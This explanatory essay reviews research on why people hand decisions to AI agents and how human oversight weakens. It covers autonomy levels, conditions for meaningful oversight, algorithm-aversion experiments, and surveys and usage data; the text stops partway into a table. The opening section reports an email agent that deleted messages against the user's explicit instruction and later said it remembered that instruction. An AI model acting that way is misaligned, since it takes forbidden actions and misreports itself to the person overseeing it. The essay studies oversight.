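# Why people hand control to AI, and what this does to human oversight

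## What is handed over when a person delegates to AI, and what is meaningful oversight?

Delegating to AI means letting an AI system make decisions or carry out actions without deciding each one oneself. For decades, people delegated narrow tasks, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude. The range has widened with AI agents, which are AI systems that can send email, buy goods or run commands as well as answer questions. The usual safeguard against their mistakes is human oversight, in which a person watches the system, or at least checks on it occasionally, and changes what it does when it goes wrong.

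Engineers have studied this division of work since the 1970s, later joined by psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Their evidence comes from laboratory experiments, surveys and records of real use, and the results often conflict, partly because "delegating" can mean giving up very different amounts of control. A person who uses an agent to clear an inbox, for example, may have handed over very little or nearly everything.

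### An agent in the inbox

Agent makers advertise email as a chore to hand over. The website of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, opens with the promise that it "Clears your inbox, sends emails" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). An agent with this access can draft, send and delete messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected such an agent to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it started deleting messages without asking. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

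Yue attributed the incident to context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working, and she said her instruction was lost in the process. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the whole inbox was. The incident record mentions only an attempt to delete. All of these accounts rest on one user's posts, so the case doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but it helps distinguish the different things a user hands over.

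A person who delegates a task to an AI agent can hand over the goal, the plan, the actions and the check that the result is right. When the task is clearing an inbox, the goal is what counts as clear and which mail matters, and the plan is which folders to go through and by what rule. Yue kept the goal, asked the agent for a plan and meant to decide on every action. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, kept little besides the goal when he had an agent get his clothes picked up for dry-cleaning. Goldman describes how the agent emailed the cleaner, settled the time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and then notified him. The check is probably the easiest of the four to lose without noticing, since a user who reads only the agent's own report of success has handed it over.

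### From advice to full delegation

A user who takes advice reads the agent's list and deletes the mail themselves. A user who approves lets the agent delete it, but only after answering an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action. A user who monitors watches the agent work and can interrupt it. A user who delegates fully leaves the agent to work and returns only for the result, or not at all. Taking advice is not delegation as defined above, and approving every deletion barely is, because the user still decides each one.

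Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked ways of dividing control between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, was about remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the scale's now usual wording, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and the person learns less about it at each level. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

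*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces a system's single level of automation with a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A mail agent can be fully automatic at reading and sorting but at level 5 for deleting. The paper also stresses that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Yue's chore changed from reading mail to supervising a program that read mail, which calls for a different kind of attention. The four functions do not include choosing the goal or checking the finished result, and both matter a good deal with an open-ended request like "clear my inbox".

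*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, instead sorts agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The last column below applies these roles to email.

| User's role | Who plans and acts | Control the user keeps | In the inbox |
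| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user, with help on request | The whole workflow | The user sorts the mail; the agent summarises a thread when asked |
| Collaborator | Both | Editing the plan directly; taking over the agent's work at any time | The agent handles newsletters while the user answers clients |
| Consultant | The agent, which regularly asks for the user's views | Pausing, commenting, requesting changes | The agent asks which senders matter and revises its rules |
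| Approver | The agent, which stops only when blocked or before consequential actions | Allowing or refusing; naming in advance what needs approval | The agent archives freely and asks before it deletes |
| Observer | The agent | Reading the log; an emergency off-switch | The agent clears everything overnight |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer could build any of the five versions from the same model with the same tools. It also shows that how busy people are is a poor measure of how much control they have. A consultant answers questions throughout the task, yet may already have lost the means to take over and perform it directly. An approver can refuse a deletion outright but may drift into what the essay calls "meaningless rubber stamping".

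Yue had asked that nothing happen without her go-ahead, which is stricter than the approver's role. In practice she was an observer, and the off-switch was on another machine. Her rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and once that sentence was gone, nothing else in the setup restrained the agent.

### What the person overseeing needs

A user may have a clear role but be unable to do any good in it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. They say its main purpose is to reduce risk. They consider oversight effective, which they use as a synonym for "meaningful", if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Put plainly, meaningful human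 oversight is supervision by a person with enough understanding, power and attention to change what the system does.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Being able to watch is not enough, and neither is having what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Yue's phone turned out to be a pseudo-option, and she gained causal power only after she ran to the computer at home.

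Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. (An intervention is any act by which a user interrupts, corrects, overrides or replaces the agent during a task.) Yue could see the deletions happening, but she didn't know beforehand that a large inbox might push her instruction out of the session, which would have been more useful. Asking the agent might not have helped, because an agent's ability to repeat a rule is weak evidence that the rule governs what it does. Futurism's *Safety Last* reported that when Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said it did.

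Self-control is the capacity to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive to the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Yue showed self-control, since she noticed and acted. By contrast, Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who is delighted to wake up and find that his agent has done eight hours of work. He is asleep while the agent works, so he can't use his off-switch, however good it is.

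The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means the person has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. Ill will obviously fails this requirement, but so does carelessness. Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had succeeded for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of lapse as "learned carelessness", a term from earlier work on automation. In their account, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and when nothing bad follows for a while, the neglect becomes a habit. They also warn of role conflicts, as when a hiring manager who wants the best candidates must also check that the software ranking them is fair. The owner of a mail agent seems to face such a conflict all the time, because they want the inbox emptied but must also hold up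 that work to check it.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They do list which circumstances usually help or harm each condition. More options for intervening improve causal power but none of the other three. Exhaustion and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, harm knowledge, self-control and intentions but leave causal power intact. These are judgments from the literature, not measured effects, but if they are right, a better stop button does not help a user who no longer checks the system's output.

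On this view, a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, knowledge and self-control, so a token role is a problem in itself. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This shows how they felt, not how well they supervised. It is even harder for designers to give overseers the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

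### Control from a distance

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The principle won wide support among scholars and policy-makers, though not from every state, before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

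Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed to match. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Yue's agent looks similar. For weeks it waited for her approval, as if it were following her wishes, but it did so only because the inbox was small. When the inbox grew, the agent's behaviour changed even though her reasons had not.

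Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group satisfies the condition, and the same gap could arise between AI developers and their customers. Yue publicly took the blame, calling it a rookie mistake, but had not foreseen the effect of compaction despite being an alignment researcher. The philosophers also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. Yue had checked for weeks, but on an inbox too small to reveal the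 fault.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account makes it easier for an absent user to count as being in control than that of Sterz and colleagues, who ask what one person can do about a risk. On this account, control in the morally relevant sense does not require anyone to be close by at the time, so a sleeping user could in principle remain in control of an agent that reliably tracked the right reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still want individuals along the chain who are both able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

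### The user who wants to be left alone

Convenience reduces people's motivation to oversee AI. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that developers design AI to minimise what its beneficiaries have to contribute. Users who want to be left alone are therefore using an agent as intended. Herrmann adds that people surrounded by many automated processes will have neither the time nor the capacity to monitor each one continuously, and proposes that they monitor only on particular occasions and intervene by exception. He also holds that review and intervention are inseparable, so his proposal depends on users recognising those occasions when they arise.

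A user who turns off approval prompts, or pays less and less attention to them (approval fatigue), gives up no formal power and can still stop the AI or refuse an action. But the user may lose the habit of checking and the desire to check, and without those, the power goes unused. Whether this happens, how quickly, and whether better design can prevent it are empirical questions that one alarming incident with an inbox cannot settle.

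How much oversight matters depends on whom it protects. Ahmed remarks that Yue's inbox may be of supreme importance only to her, and a user who risks losing old mail to avoid interruptions is making a choice about their own affairs. But if the agent forwards a confidential attachment to the wrong list, this harms people who never agreed to the risk and cannot see how closely the user was watching. The user has to deal with every prompt, while others bear part of the harm from a mistake, so the user has less reason to stay alert when alertness protects someone else. This is one argument for making oversight a legal duty instead of leaving it to the user's preference.

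A user's control over a system also does not guarantee that it treats other people well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A mail agent that sends spam for its owner, as instructed, is under control in their sense. The recipients are protected only if the reasons of employers, designers or legislators count as well. Greenstein seems to draw a similar line in practice. He told Goldman that an agent might reasonably scan LinkedIn messages or track the news overnight, but he was not sure he would have it answer customer feedback while he slept.

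## When do people prefer to let an algorithm decide?

Psychologists and economists have studied how people choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to an algorithm, mostly using systems simpler than AI agents, such as statistical models that forecast students' results. In a simple task, researchers can compare what people chose with what would have earned them the most. For some years the results seemed to conflict. Some experiments found that people preferred human judgment to an algorithm's (algorithm aversion), and others found the reverse (algorithm appreciation).

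### Before and after a visible mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and used details from real business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten students or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen the model make 15 forecasts and learned the correct answers. Others had seen only their own results, both, or neither.

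The model beat people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting students' success, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of those who had watched it beat the human forecaster, though the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

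Dietvorst and colleagues trace the effect to lost confidence in the model. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants did not reliably lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, read advice of 163 and settled on 153 had moved halfway, a "weight on advice" of 50%. Everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and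 others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards the people's. The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%). It even appeared when participants predicted how much one stranger would like another as a date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 other researchers to predict the dating result, and on average those researchers expected algorithm aversion.

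Differences in what the participants had seen explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues studied people who had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. They point out that Dietvorst's participants, too, either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw it perform. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. If so, Summer Yue had little reason to become averse to her mail agent, which had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

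The experiments also measured different kinds of behaviour. Betting on a model for ten forecasts in a row is delegation, whereas a person who only moves an estimate towards advice still picks the final number.

Experience also affects how much people rely on an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Members of the public did not rely too heavily on algorithms. In a further experiment, the algorithm's estimate was the average of 314 people's guesses, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it.

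### Capability and personal treatment

People accept algorithms in some fields and resist them in others even before anything has gone wrong, so visible error can't explain all the variation. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that people appreciate AI only when they judge it more capable than a human and think the task doesn't call for personal treatment. To test this, they pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

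Where both conditions held, the average effect was d = 0.27 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Everywhere else it was d = −0.50, in favour of humans (−0.63 to −0.37). The statistic d is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A d of 0.27 therefore means that responses to AI were, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable.

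If ratings follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen person who rated an AI gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated a human about 58% of the time. With a d of −0.50, this happens about 36% of the time. The aversion is therefore larger than the appreciation, but many people in every setting go against the average.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, where they want personal treatment, although AI performs at least as well as people at these tasks. A recruiter may regard ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while an applicant feels that it is very personal.

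The pooled figures compare tasks that coders rated for how capable AI seemed and how personal the task was, but those tasks may differ in other ways too. The figure of −0.50 combines tasks where AI seems less capable, tasks that seem personal and tasks that are both. Appreciation was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so a favourable opinion of AI may overstate people's readiness to use it. The framework also doesn't account for a person who trusts the AI, needs no personal treatment and still wants to make the decision.

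### Distrust of the machine or the wish to decide

In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the person was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate, but when the alternative was their own estimate, only 66% did. Overconfidence might explain the gap, because participants trusted their own estimates more than another participant's. Distrust of the algorithm cannot explain it, because the algorithm was the same in both cases.

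In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let each participant decide whose quiz answer had to be right for a bet to pay out, their own or a partner's. To account for overconfidence, the researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought they and their partner were to answer correctly. Given those beliefs, participants would have maximised their expected money by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%.

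The difference is evidence of a control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to decide personally. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant gave up 8–15% of expected earnings from the bets, which would be $0.80 to $1.50 on a bet with an expected value of $10. The partner was human, so dislike of machines played no part. The setting still differs from delegating to AI, because participants who bet on themselves were paid according to their own knowledge, which they may have enjoyed for its own sake.

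In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. The same participants could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They delegated to both less than would have been best for them, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, the opposite of what one would expect if distrust of machines were the main obstacle. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a general preference for making one's own decisions.

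That preference may be easy to satisfy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast the maths results of 20 high school students, as percentile ranks. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

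In an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 76% of those who could make small adjustments and 73% of those who could overrule half the forecasts. Most did not use all the freedom they had. Participants with a 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average, and only 39% of those allowed ten changes made all ten. Participants who could modify the model also forecast more accurately than those who could not, because more of them relied on it.

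In a later experiment, letting people make larger adjustments to the model's forecasts made little difference to how many chose to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care little about how much. This helps anyone trying to get people to use a better forecaster, but it is a concern for human oversight, because users may be equally content with a control too weak to stop a harmful action. Their satisfaction with the controls is therefore poor evidence that the controls are adequate.

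### Investing and dating

How much people value control over a decision depends on what they get for giving it up. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) varied control and the quality of the result in three experiments with 210 or 211 participants each. Participants read descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm side by side, then marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option offered either a better or a worse result, and either gave the participant the final say or required them to accept an automatic decision.

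The first experiment asked people to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, participants had a real £1 to invest, and those with control could press a button to buy or abort. The third was about an imagined dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. The table shows how the average preference changed when the algorithm offered more.

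| Experiment | Algorithm offers the better result | Algorithm leaves the user the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined investment | from 2.57 to 4.97 | from 3.49 to 3.99 |
| Real £1 investment | from 3.07 to 5.11 | no reliable change |
| Imagined dating match | from 2.89 to 4.19 | from 2.66 to 4.36 |

Changing the human expert's offer had effects of similar size in the opposite direction. In both investment experiments, each option's expected return accounted for 20–26% of the variation in preferences. Control accounted for at most 2%, and with real money it had no detectable effect. In the dating experiment, control accounted for 13–15% and accuracy for 8–10%.

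Schaap and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge success. In investing, success means profit, so a higher return is a clear reason to choose one option. It is less clear what makes a good date, and a bad choice may affect a person's sense of who they are. The difference may also have a practical reason, since an amateur investor who can veto a trade has little chance of improving on it, while someone looking for a partner knows things about their own taste that no expert does.

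The size of the offers probably also matters. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%. This could explain why people gave less weight to better results in dating, but not why they gave more weight to control.

Neither investment experiment showed a general preference for humans. In dating, participants slightly preferred humans, averaging 3.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores favor the algorithm. When both options offered the same degree of control, the average was about 3.1. But participants clearly preferred an algorithm that left them the final say to a human who did not, with an average of 5.55. None of the participants could make the investment or find the date entirely alone, so the experiments are better evidence of what people want from a delegate than of whether they want one.

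### The advisor people like and the delegate that earns more

A modern language model can advise, criticise or act, so researchers can vary the user's role while keeping the AI the same. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this with 243 people in 81 groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a good trade could leave both sides better off. Each group played three games, each with a different form of help from an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Advisor" proposed a move that the player could accept or change. A "Coach" commented on the player's draft move. A "Delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On every turn, players could instead choose to act without the AI.

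When asked which form they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, and 21% wanted none. One who liked the Advisor explained, "I also like that I still have full control." One who preferred the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

Yet only access to the Delegate seemed to raise the groups' earnings. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points, while access to the Advisor added less than 1 and access to the Coach under 3. Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's effect significant in their abstract, and taken alone it is (p = 0.033, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if access had no effect). But they tested three forms of help at once, and their correction for this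 raises the p-value to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that people prefer the Advisor is therefore much stronger than the evidence that access to the Delegate raises earnings.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to people changing or ignoring proposals that would have earned more, which they call a "human filter." Players changed 29% of the Advisor's proposals before sending them, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After hearing from the Coach, they revised their own offers only 31% of the time.

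Other figures in the study fit this explanation less well. Accepted trades that began with the AI created nearly the same joint gain in Advisor games (3.20) as in Delegate games (3.29). The difference was larger for trades that players proposed by hand, which created 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Good AI offers may have improved everyone's bargaining. But the researchers acknowledge that the better bargainers may also have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was full delegation.

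Choosing the Advisor does not clearly show a control premium either. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants that the AI bargained better than people, so those who kept control may just have doubted that it did. The AI also took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn. This left players less time to consider what the Advisor or Coach had written, while the Delegate needed nothing further from them. Players' behaviour was also less lopsided than their stated preferences. They used the Delegate for 48.5% of their offers when they had it, and the Advisor for 54.9%. Many players whose favourite was not the Delegate still used it on some turns.

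Someone who delegates to an AI must judge it before seeing what it will do, which is harder than deciding whether to adopt an answer it has already given. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two decisions in 24 matches of a question-answering game, in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The players made 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about adopting an answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone.

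Players missed a correct AI suggestion in only 3.7% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.5%. But when an AI suggestion agreed with their own mistaken first answer, they failed to take correct help 60.7% of the time. The models' reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide when human and AI disagreed. A person who sees the answer first can check it, but how well depends on their own view of the question. Someone who delegates beforehand can judge only by the agent's reputation.

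### Effort and blame

People also give up decisions for reasons that have little to do with who would decide better, such as the effort of thinking about the options. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), participants faced 18 small investment problems. In each, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or let a person called Pat choose for free. They knew that Pat usually made the most common choices, but not what Pat had chosen.

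Participants gave up control 31% of the time when they had already made a choice that would stand by default. The rate was 55% when they were seeing the problem for the first time and had to choose an option to keep control, and 46% when they had already worked through the problems once but had to choose again. Participants knew equally little about Pat's choices in each case, so the difference comes from the effort of choosing. The percentages are hard to apply elsewhere because of the fee, and Pat was a person, not an algorithm. Still, an AI agent that keeps asking its user to make new choices may encourage that user to hand over control entirely.

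Delegating a decision can also shift its moral burden. In surveys and hypothetical dilemmas, people usually say they do not want machines to make moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a real choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. Some could pass the choice to an AI and others to another participant, and neither group would learn the outcome. Those who could delegate to an AI did so significantly more often.

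Participants rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as a sign that people adjust their beliefs to justify handing over responsibility. Nobody knows quite how good an AI's moral judgment is, so people can choose an estimate that suits them. This is a problem for human oversight, because wanting to avoid a decision may itself raise a person's opinion of the AI that makes it.

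The donation did not affect participants' own pay, so this was relief from responsibility rather than a way to profit from someone else's wrongdoing. The temptation to delegate may be greater when the user gains. Hüholt and Szech cite an argument by Köbis and others that delegating to AI can make unethical behaviour easier by creating psychological distance and reducing guilt. They also cite evidence that people leave a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefits them. People who do this may have the power and knowledge to step in but lack the intention that meaningful human oversight requires.

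### Delegation as an inequality

One can put these motives on a single scale by expressing each as the amount of money it is worth to the person. On this simple model, a person delegates when

(A − H) × S + E + B > C + V

A is the person's estimate of the chance that the agent gets the decision right, and H is their estimate of the chance that they would get it right alone. S is the stakes, or how much better a right decision is than a wrong one. E is the effort saved, B the relief from blame, C the burden of checking the agent, and V the value of making the decision oneself. None of the experiments above estimated all of these at once, so the inequality is a way to organise the evidence and cannot predict anyone's behaviour without further measurement.

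People do not always keep important decisions for themselves. Higher stakes give more weight to the perceived difference in accuracy, so they make people more likely to delegate if they think the agent is more accurate than they are, and less likely if they think it is less accurate. The terms can also affect one another. A wish to escape blame may raise people's estimates of the agent's accuracy, as it seems to have done in the donation experiments. V, the value a person places on making the decision themselves, can be negative for people who dislike deciding, like the player who wanted someone else to do it.

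Suppose a woman is renewing her home insurance, and the wrong policy would cost her £200 (all numbers here are invented). She thinks she would choose correctly 70% of the time and that her AI agent, with some checking, would do so 80% of the time. The difference in accuracy is worth 0.10 × £200, or £20. Delegating also saves her effort she values at £15 and worry about blame she values at £3. Against that, checking costs her £5, and she values making the choice herself at £10. The benefits of delegating total £38 and the costs total £15, so she delegates.

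| Situation | (A − H) × S | E + B | C | V | Left side against right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | £20 | £18 | £5 | £10 | £38 > £15 | Delegate |
| After she sees the agent make a mistake | −£10 | £18 | £5 | £10 | £8 < £15 | Decide herself |
| After the mistake, if she may adjust its choice | −£10 | £18 | £5 | £2 | £8 > £7 | Delegate |

In the second row, the mistake has lowered her estimate of the agent's accuracy to 65%, so she makes the decision herself even though it means more work. In the third row, the agent is no better than before, but the right to make small adjustments reduces what she feels she is giving up from £10 to £2, so she lets the agent decide again.

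If she delegates, she also has to choose whether to check the agent's work. Suppose that in the original situation the agent would be right 78% of the time without her checks and 80% with them. Her checks are then worth 0.02 × £200, or £4, but cost her £5, so she does best to delegate without checking. Now suppose that the wrong policy would also leave a neighbour with £100 of uncovered water damage. The checks would reduce their combined expected loss by £6, which is more than the checks cost, but she still has no reason to make them if she counts only her own £4. She would check if she had to pay for the neighbour's damage, or if checking cost her £3.

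## How much control do people give AI agents in practice?

Outside the laboratory, evidence on delegation comes from surveys of what people say they would hand over and from companies' records of what their customers did hand over. Most people surveyed want to keep some say in what an AI agent does, yet many users in the company records have switched off the approval prompts that give them a say. Part of this gap is real, but much of it comes from comparing different people, tasks and units.

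### What people say they want

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each participant rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

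In most ratings, participants wanted AI to do part of the task. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), ratings averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health. For communication tasks, participants wanted to hand over everything in 25.3% of ratings.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to wanting automation, holding constant the other attitudes, the area of life and the participant's background. Trust mattered most, and people who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more if they liked AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that automation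 would make their life less fulfilling (−0.08 per point).

Worry about privacy made no measurable difference after this adjustment (0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043). The interval is narrow, so a large direct effect is unlikely. But the model compares people who trust the agent equally, so it would miss any effect privacy worries have by lowering trust and thereby making people less willing to delegate. Even so, privacy concerns do not necessarily stop people from wanting automation. Personal finance tied with mental health for the greatest privacy concern, yet participants wanted considerably more automation of it (2.07 against 1.51).

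Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. In 66.2% of usable answers they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48.0% they asked the AI to do the task itself, with some asking for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while a person keeps authority over important decisions. The evidence that people want to keep this authority is thin, because participants explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of answers, though others may have taken that right for granted.

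Workers have similarly mixed views about automating their own work. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks done at a computer, between January and May 2025. The average rating favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even though the researchers had first asked workers to consider their job security and how much they enjoyed the task. Workers most often said they wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work.

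Workers and AI experts also rated each task on a five-level scale of human involvement, from none to continuous. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks and the same level for 26.9%. Shao and colleagues interpret this to mean that workers want more human agency. However, they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so some may have chosen a higher level because they doubted the AI's ability.

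People express more dissatisfaction when asked broad questions about control. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure. The question could cover a bank's credit model as well as a person's own agent, so some respondents may have been objecting to AI they never chose. Nearly three-quarters of people in the same survey said they would let AI help with everyday tasks at least a little. In February 2026, 36% of respondents to another Pew survey said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, up from 22% two years earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

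Few people would let an AI agent act unchecked. The pollster YouGov asked Americans what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. For every task on the list, no more than 28% said they would definitely or probably allow it. Negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering calls and messages each reached 28%. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of AI agents for household energy, every participant at first preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some expected to give it more independence once they trusted it.

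### What programmers do

Detailed records of how people supervise agents come mainly from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected the figures below, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approve, which let it act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), adds data on users' settings in June. The percentages in the two documents refer to different things. A session is a whole conversation with the agent, while a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Shell commands are typed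 instructions that can run programs and move or delete files.

| What Anthropic measured | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full auto-approve, users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% of sessions | Anthropic, February |
| Full auto-approve, users with 750 sessions | over 40% of sessions | Anthropic, February |
| Interruptions, users with about 10 sessions | 5% of turns | Anthropic, February |
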